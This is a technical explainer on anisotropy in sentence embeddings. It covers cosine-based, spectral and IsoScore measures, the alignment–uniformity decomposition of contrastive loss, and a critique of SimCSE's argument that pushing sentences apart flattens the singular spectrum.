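# Contrastive training as a remedy for anisotropy in sentence embeddings

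## Sentence embeddings and how their anisotropy is measured

A sentence embedding is a single vector, usually several hundred numbers long, that represents a whole sentence. Search engines and clustering programs compare these vectors instead of the sentences, on the assumption that sentences with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. Pretrained language models produce such vectors as a by-product of learning to predict words. If the vectors are used unmodified, their similarities match human judgements poorly, and even two sentences picked at random tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. This uneven spread over the directions of the space is called anisotropy, and an even spread is called isotropy. Contrastive training, in which a model learns to pick out each sentence's partner from among other sentences, spreads the vectors out and improves their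 match with human judgements. Because both changes come from the same training run, seeing them together does not show that the first causes the second.

### From token vectors to a sentence vector

Most of the early experiments used BERT, an encoder that Google released in 2018. BERT splits a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers. The base version has 12 layers, each of which outputs a vector of 768 numbers for every token. To get a single vector for the sentence, the user has to derive it from these token vectors, a step called pooling.

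One common way to get a sentence embedding from BERT is to take the vector of the first token, a special marker placed before every input. BERT's pretraining used this vector as a summary of the input when predicting whether one sentence follows another. The other common way is to average the vectors of all the tokens. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, averaged over the last one or two layers because averages had consistently beaten the first-token vector in earlier tests. Other groups average the first and last layers. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius (2025), in *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models*, review many refinements, including giving frequent words less weight and using a prompt that makes the model compress the sentence into one masked word.

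Representing each sentence as a single vector saves computation when comparing many sentences. BERT can also compare two sentences accurately by processing them together, but every pair then needs its own run. Reimers and Gurevych (*Sentence-BERT*, 2019) calculated that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences this way takes about 50 million runs, or 65 hours on the hardware of the time. With one embedding per sentence, the same search needs only 10,000 runs, which take about five seconds, plus a hundredth of a second for the comparisons.

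The comparison itself is nearly always cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed, whatever their lengths. It takes little compute, and Reimers and Gurevych got roughly the same results with Euclidean and Manhattan distance. But BERT's pretraining doesn't guarantee that the cosine between two sentence vectors reflects how similar the sentences are in meaning. As Li and colleagues point out, pretraining multiplies context vectors only with the vectors of candidate words, never with each other. It does pull contexts that predict the same words towards the same word vectors, and so towards each other, which is why Li and colleagues expected cosine similarity to track meaning at least indirectly.

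### Scoring, and a puzzle

Tests of semantic textual similarity (STS) measure how well the cosines between sentence embeddings agree with human ratings. Annotators rate the similarity of sentence pairs from 0 to 5. The evaluator computes the cosine for each pair, then uses Spearman's rank correlation to compare the ranking by cosine with the ranking by rating. Papers conventionally multiply the correlation by 100, so 100 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are uncorrelated. The usual suite has seven tests: one for each year from 2012 to 2016, the STS Benchmark (8,628 pairs from captions, news and forums, of which 1,379 form the test set) and SICK-Relatedness.

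Since the score depends only on the order of the cosines, an encoder whose cosines all fall between 0.90 and 0.99 could in principle score 100. High cosines between unrelated sentences therefore don't lower the score by themselves, but whatever produces them can if it also puts sentence pairs in the wrong order.

Reimers and Gurevych evaluated untuned BERT-base on the seven tests. Its mean score was 54.81 when they averaged the last-layer vectors and 29.19 when they used the first-token vector. GloVe, a 2014 method that assigns each word one fixed vector regardless of context, scored 61.32 when they averaged the word vectors in each sentence. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, averaged BERT's first and last layers and reached 56.70, still below GloVe. With this averaging, BERT scored 39.70 on the 2012 test, compared with GloVe's 55.14, but it beat GloVe on SICK-Relatedness, 62.06 to 53.76.

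These figures can be compared only with others scored the same way. Each yearly test contains several subsets, and papers either pool all the pairs before ranking them or score each subset separately and take a weighted mean. Gao and colleagues found that papers had mixed the two methods without saying so. Their own 56.70 comes from pooling, and they reprint 63.69 from earlier papers for what they label as the same vectors under the weighted mean. The scoring method cannot explain the whole difference, because the STS Benchmark has no such subsets and its two figures, 53.87 and 59.04, also differ. GloVe's 61.32 comes from pooling, so the higher 63.69 does not show that these vectors outperform GloVe.

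A 12-layer network that takes context into account therefore did worse than a table of fixed word vectors. The information seems to be in the network's vectors, but in a form that cosine similarity doesn't capture. When researchers train a simple classifier on the frozen vectors for seven tasks, such as sentiment and question type, averaged BERT vectors reach 84.94 percent accuracy and averaged GloVe vectors reach 81.52 percent, according to figures collected by Gao and colleagues.

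### The narrow cone

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) fed sentences from the STS tests to BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo (an older recurrent model), sampled 1,000 word vectors from each layer, and computed the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words. If the vectors' directions were evenly spread, the average would be 0. It was above 0 in every layer except ELMo's input layer, which doesn't use context. In GPT-2, the average was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh described the vectors as lying in a narrow cone.

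That paper studied word embeddings and included no experiments on sentence embeddings. It suggested that contextual word vectors might benefit from a correction similar to subtracting the mean, which was known to help fixed word vectors, though contextual vectors had already performed very well while highly anisotropic. A year later, Li and colleagues extended the concern to sentences. They reasoned that because BERT's sentence vectors are averages of its token vectors, the sentence vectors should also lie in a cone, which should make their cosine similarities less reliable. They state in their abstract that the anisotropic space "harms its performance of semantic similarity".

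The first half of this inference is sound. Averaging many token vectors partly cancels their individual differences but keeps what they share, so sentence averages should crowd together more than the tokens do. The second half needed different evidence. Li and colleagues used BERT's word vectors as a surrogate for its sentence vectors and found that the word vectors' position in the space varied with word frequency, which shows that something other than meaning shapes the space. Their finding doesn't settle whether the narrowness of the cone is what harms the sentence embeddings, and the answer depends on how "narrow" is defined.

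### Three measures

The commonest measure is the one Ethayarajh used, the average cosine. One draws $N$ random pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ from the set of embeddings and computes

$$\text{average cosine}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(x_i,y_i)$$

For a large sample, the average cosine between embeddings equals the squared length of their mean after each embedding is scaled to length 1. It therefore measures only how far the vectors lean in one shared direction. This lean usually comes from a common offset, a mean vector that all the embeddings in the set share. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports the average cosine together with a more direct measure of the offset, the length of the mean vector divided by the mean length of the vectors. If all vectors have the same length, the average cosine is the square of this ratio.

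The singular spectrum is the set of singular values of a matrix whose rows are the embeddings. Each value gives the overall size of the embeddings along one of a set of perpendicular directions, which together span the embedding space. The more steeply the values fall off, the more the embeddings are concentrated in a few directions. When Gao and colleagues plotted the singular values for embeddings of the STS Benchmark sentences, those of untuned BERT fell off fastest of all the unsupervised models they compared. What a steep spectrum means depends on whether the mean embedding was subtracted first. Without that step, a large offset shared by all the embeddings produces one very large singular value. Subtracting the mean removes the offset, and the squared singular values are then proportional to the variances along the principal axes.

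IsoScore condenses the centred spectrum into one number. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, start from the textbook definition, under which a distribution is isotropic when its variance is the same in all directions. They rotate the cloud onto its principal axes, list the variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$, and measure how far the normalised list lies from a list of ones. Their formula has several steps, but it simplifies to

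$$k=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad \text{IsoScore}=\frac{k-1}{n-1}$$

Here $k$ is effectively the number of dimensions the cloud uses. If the variance is equal in 5 of 9 dimensions and zero in the rest, $k$ is 5 and the IsoScore is 0.5. The score is 0 for a line and 1 for a ball, and it doesn't change when the cloud is moved, rotated or uniformly stretched.

Two clouds of points in the plane show how much these measures can disagree. The first is round, with variance 1 in both directions, and is centred on the point (10, 0). All its points lie in nearly the same direction from the origin, so the average cosine is about 0.99, yet subtracting the mean makes the cloud perfectly isotropic. The second, an illustration from Rudman and colleagues, is centred on the origin, with variance 75 along one axis and 1 along the other. This cloud is close to a line, so most pairs of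 points have a cosine near 1 or −1. These values cancel because every point has an equally likely counterpart on the opposite side of the origin, and the average cosine is 0.

| Cloud | Average cosine | Singular values before centring | Singular values after centring | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round, with a large offset | 0.99 | 10 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 1 |
| The same, mean subtracted | 0 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 1 |
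| Elongated, no offset | 0 | 8.7 : 1 | 8.7 : 1 | 0.03 |

The spectrum before centring is steep for both clouds and can hardly tell them apart, although their geometry has little in common. For STS scores the difference matters. Write two embeddings as $m+u$ and $m+v$, where $m$ is the common offset. When $m$ is much longer than $u$ and $v$,

$$\cos(m+u,\,m+v)\approx 1-\frac{\|u_\perp-v_\perp\|^2}{2\|m\|^2}$$

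where $u_\perp$ and $v_\perp$ are the parts of $u$ and $v$ at right angles to $m$. A large offset squeezes every cosine towards 1, yet the cosines still rank pairs by the distance between their deviations from the mean, and the ranking is all that Spearman's correlation uses. Centring would alter the order mainly where the deviations differ a good deal in length. In the elongated cloud, by contrast, the cosine depends almost entirely on the long axis. If that axis encodes something other than meaning, the order suffers, and subtracting the mean is no help.

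### What the measures find in trained models

Trained models have both properties. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measured the common offset in GPT-2 and Gemma-2, using one mean vector for each token type. In GPT-2, these vectors typically lie around 0.8 times the offset's length from their centre in the early and middle layers, and 0.3 times in the last. In the deeper layers of Gemma-2, the ratio is 0.6 to 0.7. A ratio of $r$ gives an average cosine of roughly $1/(1+r^2)$, or 0.61 in GPT-2's early and middle layers and 0.92 in its last. These estimates are close to what Ethayarajh found in 2019, so the offset alone can account for most of the cone in GPT-2.

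Rudman and colleagues went further, arguing that average cosine similarity does not measure isotropy at all, because it changes with the mean of the vectors and isotropy by definition does not. They concluded that earlier findings based on it are misleading. Their results for GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT make the models look worse in one respect, because the IsoScore stayed below 0.18 in every layer. It did not decline significantly from early to late layers. They also disputed that the vectors necessarily form a narrow cone.

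Part of this disagreement is over a definition. Cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, so the offset affects any comparison of raw embeddings by cosine, whatever the offset is called. One of their points is also doubtful. Their average cosines were much lower than those in earlier papers, which they attribute to sampling noise because some of those papers drew only 1,000 pairs. But with 1,000 independent pairs, the mean of a quantity between −1 and 1 has a standard error of at most about 0.03, far too small to turn a low value into one near 1. The choice of text and tokens is a more likely reason. Their main point, that a low average cosine does not show how evenly the variance is spread, still holds.

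Recent work treats low average cosine and even variance as separate properties. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) lists them as distinct meanings of "isotropy" and measures the evenness of variance with IsoScore. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) also uses IsoScore for this, in embedding models that take a task prompt. In *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, Meyer and Buys (2026) show that one property can change with little or no change in the other. They continued the pretraining of nine Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on ten African languages and added a penalty on either pairwise cosines or low IsoScore. The cosine penalty lowered the average cosine in the final layer of Qwen3 8B by 0.691, but its IsoScore did not change to three decimal places. The IsoScore penalty raised the IsoScore of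 Llama 3.1 8B by 0.027 and lowered its average cosine by only 0.049. These measurements are of token vectors rather than sentence embeddings, but they suggest that a drop in average cosine does not prove that a model has begun to use more of its dimensions.

There is some evidence that uneven variance interferes with cosine comparisons. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) applied 19 similarity measures to 19 encoders on seven datasets. No alternative beat cosine by a usable margin where the variance was evenly spread. Where it was concentrated in a few directions, measures based on the rank order of a vector's entries, or on absolute differences, did better than cosine by around 20 percent in relative terms. Each comparison used the same embeddings, so cosine itself caused that part of the loss. This is slightly at odds with Reimers and Gurevych's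 finding that the choice of distance hardly mattered, though they tried only two alternatives. The absolute gain was also modest, because cosine scored low on the encoders with concentrated variance. A better similarity measure therefore seems to recover only some of the lost performance.

Contrastive training improves scores far more. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, contrastive training without labelled data raised BERT-base's average score on the seven STS tests from 56.70 to 76.25 and flattened the singular spectrum of the embeddings. But the training also changes which sentences are close to each other, and that alone could raise the score, so it is unclear whether the wider spread of the vectors causes the improvement.

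## How the contrastive loss divides into alignment and uniformity

The contrastive loss pulls each sentence towards a positive partner and pushes it away from other sentences, called negatives. In *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, Wang and Isola (2020) proved that with very many negatives the loss separates into one term for the pull (alignment) and one for the push (uniformity), and they proposed a simple metric for each. Other researchers later trained sentence encoders directly on the two metrics, and these did much worse on STS than encoders trained with the contrastive loss.

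### One sentence through the loss

Suppose a batch contains $N$ sentences, each with a partner. The partner can be a paraphrase from a labelled dataset, or the same sentence encoded a second time with random noise inside the network. The encoder turns sentence $i$ and its partner into vectors, and the training program scales both to length 1, giving $h_i$ and $h_i'$. The partners of the other $N-1$ sentences serve as negatives. They cost almost nothing, because the batch already contains their embeddings. The loss for sentence $i$ is

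$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{h_i\cdot h_i'/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{h_i\cdot h_j'/\tau}}$$

Since every vector has length 1, $h_i\cdot h_j'$ is a cosine similarity. The temperature $\tau$ is commonly 0.05 for sentence encoders. The fraction is a softmax, which converts the $N$ cosines into positive numbers that sum to 1. Each number serves as the model's probability that the corresponding candidate is the true partner. The loss is close to 0 when the true partner gets nearly all the probability.

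This example uses a batch of four and the sentence "A dog runs along the beach". The cosines below are invented, but the rest follows from the formula.

| Candidate | Cosine | Cosine / 0.05 | Probability | Force on the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its partner | 0.9 | 18 | 0.879 | pull of 2.43 |
| "A dog sleeps on the sofa" | 0.8 | 16 | 0.119 | push of 2.38 |
| "A man swims in the sea" | 0.6 | 12 | 0.002 | push of 0.04 |
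| "The bank raised its rates" | 0.5 | 10 | 0.0003 | push of 0.006 |

The loss is $-\log 0.879$, or 0.13. The forces in the last column come from the gradient, which Li, Zhang and Nie (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of Contrastive Sentence Representation Learning*, write in a form equivalent to

$$\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial h_i}=\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{j\neq i}p_{ij}\,(h_j'-h_i')$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of candidate $j$. Training moves $h_i$ in the opposite direction, towards the partner and away from the negatives. Each negative pushes in proportion to its probability, and the pull of the partner equals the sum of the pushes. The other sleeping dog supplies almost all of the push here. (Only the part of each force at right angles to $h_i$ matters, since rescaling to length 1 cancels any change along $h_i$ itself.) The optimiser then adjusts the network's weights, so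 one sentence's update also moves sentences outside the batch.

The formula also shows why embeddings in a narrow cone can't achieve a low loss. Suppose the batch has 64 sentences, the partner's cosine is a perfect 1, and the negatives' cosines average 0.99. The exponentials then differ by a factor of only about 1.2, and the loss can't fall below 3.96. Random guessing would give $\log 64$, or 4.16. If the negatives' average cosine drops to 0.5, the lower bound drops to 0.003. Training therefore has to shrink a large common offset to reduce the loss much, whether or not shrinking it helps to rank sentence pairs by meaning.

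### The limit of many negatives

Taking the logarithm apart gives

$$\ell_i=-\frac{h_i\cdot h_i'}{\tau}+\log\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{h_i\cdot h_j'/\tau}$$

The left-hand term falls as the partner comes closer. The sum on the right falls as the candidates move away, but it includes the partner, so the two terms still overlap. Wang and Isola got rid of the overlap by letting the number of negatives, $M$, grow without limit. The partner then becomes one item among very many, and the sum approaches $M$ times an average over all the data. They subtracted $\log M$, because the loss grows by that amount simply from having more candidates, and proved that the remainder tends to

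$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h\cdot h'\big]+\mathbb{E}_{h}\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{g}\big[e^{h\cdot g/\tau}\big]\Big]$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are the embeddings of a positive pair, and $g$ is the embedding of an independently drawn sentence. The left-hand term is smallest exactly when the two embeddings in every positive pair coincide. The right-hand term is smallest when the embeddings are uniformly distributed over the sphere, provided some encoder can produce that distribution.

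The error of the approximation shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$, the usual rate for an average of $M$ random draws, so halving it takes four times as many negatives. For a given $M$, the size of the error depends on the temperature. At 0.05, the exponential for a cosine of 1 is $e^{40}$ times the exponential for a cosine of −1. A few close neighbours can therefore dominate the average, and a batch of 64 may contain none of them. As a result, the theorem describes BERT-size sentence training less accurately than image training with thousands of negatives.

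Training follows the gradient of the loss, and a limit for the loss's value doesn't guarantee much about that gradient. *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) proves that both the value and the gradient converge in the large-batch limit. When all inputs are of one kind, such as text, the limiting energy is also strictly convex.

### What the two metrics measure

Wang and Isola turned the two terms into metrics that anyone can compute for a finished encoder:

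$$\text{alignment}=\mathbb{E}\,\|h-h'\|^2,\qquad \text{uniformity}=\log\mathbb{E}\,e^{-2\|h-g\|^2}$$

Lower values are better for both metrics. The exponential in the uniformity metric is a Gaussian potential, which is 1 for two embeddings at the same point and nearly 0 for two on opposite sides of the sphere. Its average is therefore high when many embeddings lie close together. The factor in the exponent is usually 2, though some papers use 1.

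Only the uniform distribution minimizes the average Gaussian potential. The potential depends only on distance, so rotating a distribution doesn't change its average potential. It is also strictly positive definite, so an equal mixture of two different distributions has a lower average potential than the mean of their separate values. If a non-uniform distribution had the lowest average potential, some rotation would turn it into a different distribution with the same value, and an equal mixture of the two would have a lower one, which is a contradiction.

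The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is $2-2\cos$, so a positive pair with a cosine of 0.9 contributes 0.2 to alignment. If every random pair had the same cosine $c$, uniformity would be $-4(1-c)$, which is −0.04 for a cosine of 0.99 and −2 for a cosine of 0.5. For vectors spread evenly over all directions in 768 dimensions, uniformity is −3.99, slightly above −4 because random cosines vary a little around 0.

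Expanding the exponential shows how uniformity relates to the older measures of anisotropy:

$$\text{uniformity}=-4+\log\Big(1+4\,\mathbb{E}[c]+8\,\mathbb{E}[c^2]+\dots\Big)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[c]$ is the average cosine. If the mean of the normalised embeddings is zero, $\mathbb{E}[c^2]$ equals $1/k$, where $k$ is the effective number of dimensions that IsoScore uses. Uniformity therefore depends on both the common offset and how evenly the variance is spread. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) derive a similar approximation in *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning*. With an exponent of 1, uniformity is about $2\mathbb{E}[c] + 2\operatorname{Var}(c) - 2$, where $c$ is the cosine of a random pair.

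This makes uniformity more informative than the average cosine in some cases. When embeddings are split evenly between two opposite directions, the average cosine is 0, but uniformity is −0.69, far above its minimum.

But the uniformity metric is more sensitive to a common offset than to the number of dimensions the embeddings use. An even spread over 100 dimensions gives −3.92, almost as good as 768, and the value rises to −3.25 only when the spread is down to about 10 dimensions. A common offset that gives every random pair a cosine of just 0.1 raises it to −3.6. So when training lowers uniformity from near 0 to −2 or −3, most of the change usually reflects a smaller offset, and it's weak evidence that the model has started to use hundreds of additional dimensions.

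Wang and Isola tested the metrics on images and text. They trained many encoders with different losses and settings, then compared each encoder's alignment and uniformity with its performance on later tasks. Both metrics correlated strongly with performance. They report that, overall, encoders trained directly on a weighted sum of the two metrics performed as well as or better than contrastively trained ones. They trained the text encoders on BookCorpus, a collection of novels, and tested them on classifying the sentiment of film and product reviews. This task depends much less on the geometry of the embeddings than STS does, because a classifier can learn which directions matter and ignore the rest, whereas an STS score depends on the unadjusted cosine.

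### In what sense the two are traded

Each metric is easy to perfect at the expense of the other. An encoder that gives every sentence the same vector has a perfect alignment of 0 but the worst possible uniformity, also 0. An encoder that gives every input an independent random direction, including partners, has the best possible uniformity but an alignment of 2. A good alignment value therefore means little for untuned BERT, because any large common offset puts all embeddings close together, whether or not they are partners.

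With unlimited data, an ideal encoder could achieve both perfect alignment and perfect uniformity if it ignored every difference within positive pairs and used the remaining differences to spread the embeddings evenly over the sphere. A finite dataset makes this impossible when the positives are altered versions of the same sentence. Perfect alignment then maps all versions of a sentence to one point, so $n$ sentences occupy at most $n$ points, and a finite set of points can't form a uniform distribution over the sphere. With a million sentences, though, the shortfall can be tiny, so the conflict is mostly theoretical.

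Lee and colleagues prove that embeddings minimizing the contrastive loss, or any of several related losses, on $n$ training examples give every positive pair a cosine of 1 and every negative pair a cosine of $-1/(n-1)$. They assume that the loss compares all $n$ examples at once and that the embeddings have at least $n-1$ dimensions. With four examples, the points form a regular tetrahedron, and every negative pair has a cosine of $-1/3$.

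They also prove a bound for any encoder with normalised outputs:

$$\text{mean positive cosine}\;\le\;1+\text{mean negative cosine}+\frac{1}{n-1}$$

Positive pairs can therefore align perfectly unless the average negative cosine falls below $-1/(n-1)$. For a large dataset, an average of −0.1 would limit the cosine of positive pairs to about 0.9, but with any average of 0 or more they can still be identical. Lee and colleagues show that a sigmoid loss, which scores each pair independently, can push the average below this threshold with some settings, while the standard contrastive loss does not at its full-batch optimum.

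For most sentence encoders, the threshold matters even less. If one network with one source of noise produces both versions of each sentence, the two versions have the same mean vector. The average cosine over all pairs, including each sentence with its own second version, is then the squared length of that mean. Since this can't be negative, the average over negative pairs is at least $-1/(n-1)$. A conflict between alignment and uniformity at the optimum therefore probably doesn't explain how sentence encoders behave.

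The conflict is more real in individual training steps. Li, Zhang and Nie show that an update can move a sentence away from its own partner, even though the loss gives the pull towards the partner the same weight as the push away from the negatives. In the earlier example, the partner is at an angle of 26 degrees and the sleeping dog is at 37 degrees. Suppose both lie in the same direction from the sentence. The sideways component of each force is proportional to the sine of the angle, which is 0.44 for the pull and 0.60 for the push. If only the sentence moves, it moves away from both. The pull would need about 1.4 times its usual weight to prevent this.

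Small batches have a separate effect when the training program splits the data into fixed batches of $m$ examples and never mixes them. Examples in different batches never serve as each other's negatives, so their embeddings can coincide. Lee and colleagues prove that positive pairs can still coincide and that the average negative cosine is still $-1/(n-1)$, but the negative cosines now vary. For large $n$, their variance can reach about $1/(m-1)$, which for batches of 64 is a standard deviation of 0.13. Most training programs reshuffle the batches, which weakens this result. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work showing that training on every possible batch restores the full-batch optimum.

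Lee and colleagues did find that, with random batches, larger batches reduced the variance of cosine similarities between negative pairs. They tested image encoders trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled photographs. The variance was 0.165 with batches of 32 and 0.140 with batches of 512, so most of it remained at the largest batch size. Adding a penalty on the variance reduced it to between 0.09 and 0.10 and improved classification accuracy, with larger gains at smaller batch sizes. They caution that the penalty may also remove variance that reflects real structure in the data.

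At the full-batch optimum, every pair of different sentences has the same cosine similarity. A close paraphrase would score no higher than an unrelated sentence, so the embeddings would be useless for ranking pairs by similarity, which semantic textual similarity (STS) tasks require. Real encoders don't reach this optimum, partly because giving every pair among a million sentences the same cosine would take 999,999 dimensions.

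For any encoder whose positives are two versions of the same sentence, randomly swapping the positions of whole pairs in the embedding space would leave alignment, uniformity and the average contrastive loss unchanged, but the STS score would fall to about 0. Low values on both metrics therefore don't guarantee a good STS score. Something else has to keep related sentences near each other. This is probably the pretrained network, which already produces similar vectors for similar inputs and can't rearrange them freely.

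### Training on the two metrics directly

We can directly test whether alignment and uniformity capture what matters in the contrastive loss by replacing the loss with them. Nie, Zhang and Mao (2023) did this for sentence encoders in *On The Inadequacy of Optimizing Alignment and Uniformity in Contrastive Learning*. Optimising the two metrics jointly gave lower STS scores than the contrastive loss and was prone to overfitting, which they didn't see with the contrastive loss. The first version of *Towards Better Understanding of Contrastive Sentence Representation Learning* describes the same difficulty for other non-contrastive objectives and reports that extensive tuning of their settings didn't remove it.

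Nie and colleagues looked for the cause in the size of the gradients during training. The gradient of the contrastive loss fades once the partner is sufficiently closer than the negatives, a property they call gradient dissipation. Consider a batch of 64 in which all 63 negatives have the same cosine. If the partner's cosine is 0.2 higher, the factor that scales the whole gradient is 0.54. If it is 0.5 higher, the factor is 0.003, and the sentence contributes almost nothing. A sum of alignment and uniformity has no such factor, so it keeps pulling the partner closer and pushing the negatives away even after the model can easily distinguish them.

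Nie and colleagues argue that this fading prevents overfitting. They built a similar cut-off into four other objectives, which matched or exceeded the contrastive loss on STS. This supports their explanation, although the new objectives may have shared other features with the contrastive loss.

Li, Zhang and Nie looked for such features by comparing the gradients of four losses that work well on STS. Besides the standard contrastive loss, they took ArcCon, which demands an extra angular margin between a sentence and its partner, and two triplet losses called MPT and MET. A triplet loss considers only the closest negative and drops to zero when the partner is closer than that negative by a set margin. Li, Zhang and Nie found that all four gradients fit one pattern:

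$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial h_i}=D_i\sum_{j\neq i}W_{ij}\,\big(h_j'-R_{ij}\,h_i'\big)$$

$D_i$ is gradient dissipation, which scales the whole gradient. $W_{ij}$ is the weight of each negative. $R_{ij}$ is the ratio of the pull towards the partner to the push from a negative. In the example with the dog on the beach, $D_i$ is 0.12 under the contrastive loss, the closest negative has 98 percent of the weight, and the ratio is 1. With alignment and uniformity in the form that Li, Zhang and Nie used, $D_i$ is always 1 and the closest negative has only 45 percent of the weight, even though there are just three negatives. The ratio changes during training.

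To examine dissipation, they simulated batches with one partner and 127 negatives over 10,000 combinations of average angles. For all four losses, the factor was about 1 when the partner and the negatives were at similar angles, and fell rapidly to 0 as the negatives moved further away. They suggest that this suits STS because human ratings are graded rather than a choice between "same" and "different", and training that drives partners and negatives as far apart as possible may erase intermediate degrees of similarity. This is a conjecture, but training BERT-base supported one part of it. Without dissipation, the cosines of partners and negatives were further apart on held-out sentences. Weakening dissipation also lowered the score on the STS Benchmark's validation set.

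They varied the other two components in the same way. The score dropped sharply when they raised the temperature in the weight term to about 0.3, where the closest negative no longer dominates. It improved as they raised the ratio from 0.25 to 2, which fits the observation that a ratio of 1 can move a sentence away from its partner. ArcCon and MET, which keep the ratio above 1 during training, also score higher than their counterparts with a ratio of 1. ArcCon scores 77.25 against 76.25 for the contrastive loss, and MET scores 78.38 against 77.25 for MPT.

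Li, Zhang and Nie then modified four objectives that do poorly on STS, changing one component at a time. One was alignment plus uniformity, and another replaced uniformity with the distance from each sentence to its nearest neighbour. The other two, Barlow Twins and VICReg, come from image research and penalise correlations between embedding dimensions. The table gives BERT-base's average score on the seven STS tests after each change.

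| Objective | Original | Dissipation added | Weight also changed | Ratio also changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment + uniformity | 62.62 | 64.53 | 77.39 | 78.40 |
| Alignment + nearest-neighbour distance | 72.73 | 77.40 | no change needed | 78.27 |
| Barlow Twins | 65.60 | 67.39 | 77.84 | 78.34 |
| VICReg | 65.53 | 68.20 | 77.90 | 78.24 |

The contrastive loss adds roughly 20 points to untuned BERT's 56.70, but training on alignment and uniformity as usually defined added only about 6. This objective rewards an even spread more directly than the contrastive loss does, so its smaller gain suggests that the spread itself is not responsible for the improvement. Barlow Twins and VICReg, which discourage redundancy between embedding dimensions, did only slightly better.

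Dissipation alone also seems to explain less than Nie and colleagues proposed. It added 2 or 3 points to three of the objectives, and concentrating the weight on the closest negatives then added about 10 to 13. Dissipation added more, nearly 5 points, only to the nearest-neighbour objective, which already concentrated on the closest negative. Since the researchers always made the changes in the same order, the table can't show the effect of the weight change alone, and the effects of the two changes may well depend on each other.

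The modified objectives' lead over the contrastive loss is less certain than their gain over the original objectives. The contrastive loss's score of 76.25 comes from the paper by Gao and colleagues, whereas the modified objectives' final scores are averages of three new runs. With RoBERTa-base, a model similar to BERT but pretrained for longer, the modified objectives scored between 76.37 and 77.15, and the contrastive loss scored 76.57. The modified form of alignment plus uniformity still scored 7.6 points higher than the original on this model, so the improvement isn't limited to BERT.

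These changes had little effect on classification, moving BERT-base's average accuracy on the usual seven tasks by between −0.5 and +0.7 points. Switching to alignment plus uniformity, which added 15.8 points on STS, added only 0.7 here. This explains much of the difference between the sentence results and those of Wang and Isola, whose text experiments used classification.

The division into two terms may still be right for sentences. The uniformity term in the limit theorem contains $e^{h\cdot g/\tau}$, and the uniformity metric, with its usual exponent of 2, contains $e^{4h\cdot g}$ once the constant is removed. The metric therefore corresponds to a temperature of 0.25, and the version that Li, Zhang and Nie trained on corresponds to 0.5. A temperature of 0.05 would require an exponent of 10. When Li, Zhang and Nie changed the weight term of this objective, they in effect made the Gaussian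 narrower, so that it responds mainly to a sentence's nearest neighbours, and the score rose from 64.53 to 77.39. For STS, separating each sentence from the few it could be confused with therefore seems to matter much more than spreading the whole set evenly over the sphere.

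## Whether pushing sentences apart must flatten the spectrum

A model could separate every sentence from its closest competitors and still use few dimensions, so pushing sentences apart need not flatten the singular spectrum. Gao and colleagues argue in the SimCSE paper that it does. Their derivation doesn't establish this, but a different calculation shows that the contrastive loss favours a flatter spectrum, to a degree that depends on the temperature.

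### The argument in SimCSE

The argument starts from the limit theorem and takes the term that falls as the negatives move away. For a finite set of $m$ sentences with normalised embeddings $h_1,\dots,h_m$, this negative term satisfies

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{h_i\cdot h_j/\tau}\Big)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\tau m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}h_i\cdot h_j$$

By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The logarithm of $e^{h_i\cdot h_j/\tau}$ is $h_i\cdot h_j/\tau$, so apart from a constant factor, the negative term is an upper bound on $S$, the sum of all the pairwise cosines.

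The argument next uses the similarity matrix, an $m\times m$ table with the cosine $h_i\cdot h_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. Its non-zero eigenvalues are the squares of the non-zero singular values of the embedding matrix before centring. Each sentence has a cosine of 1 with itself, so every diagonal entry is 1 and the eigenvalues add up to $m$. Gao and colleagues then cite Jorma Merikoski's 1984 theorem that, if all the entries are positive, the largest eigenvalue, $\Lambda$, is at most $S$.

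Training lowers the negative term, which limits $S$, which in turn limits $\Lambda$. Since the eigenvalues have a fixed total, when $\Lambda$ is smaller the others must add up to more, and the spectrum becomes flatter.

### Why the bound has no force

Both inequalities are correct, but $S$ is too high a limit on $\Lambda$ to be useful. A similarity matrix's eigenvalues sum to $m$ and none are negative, so $\Lambda$ can't exceed $m$. The theorem applies only when all the cosines are positive, and then $S$ is always larger than $m$, because it adds the positive off-diagonal entries to the $m$ from the diagonal.

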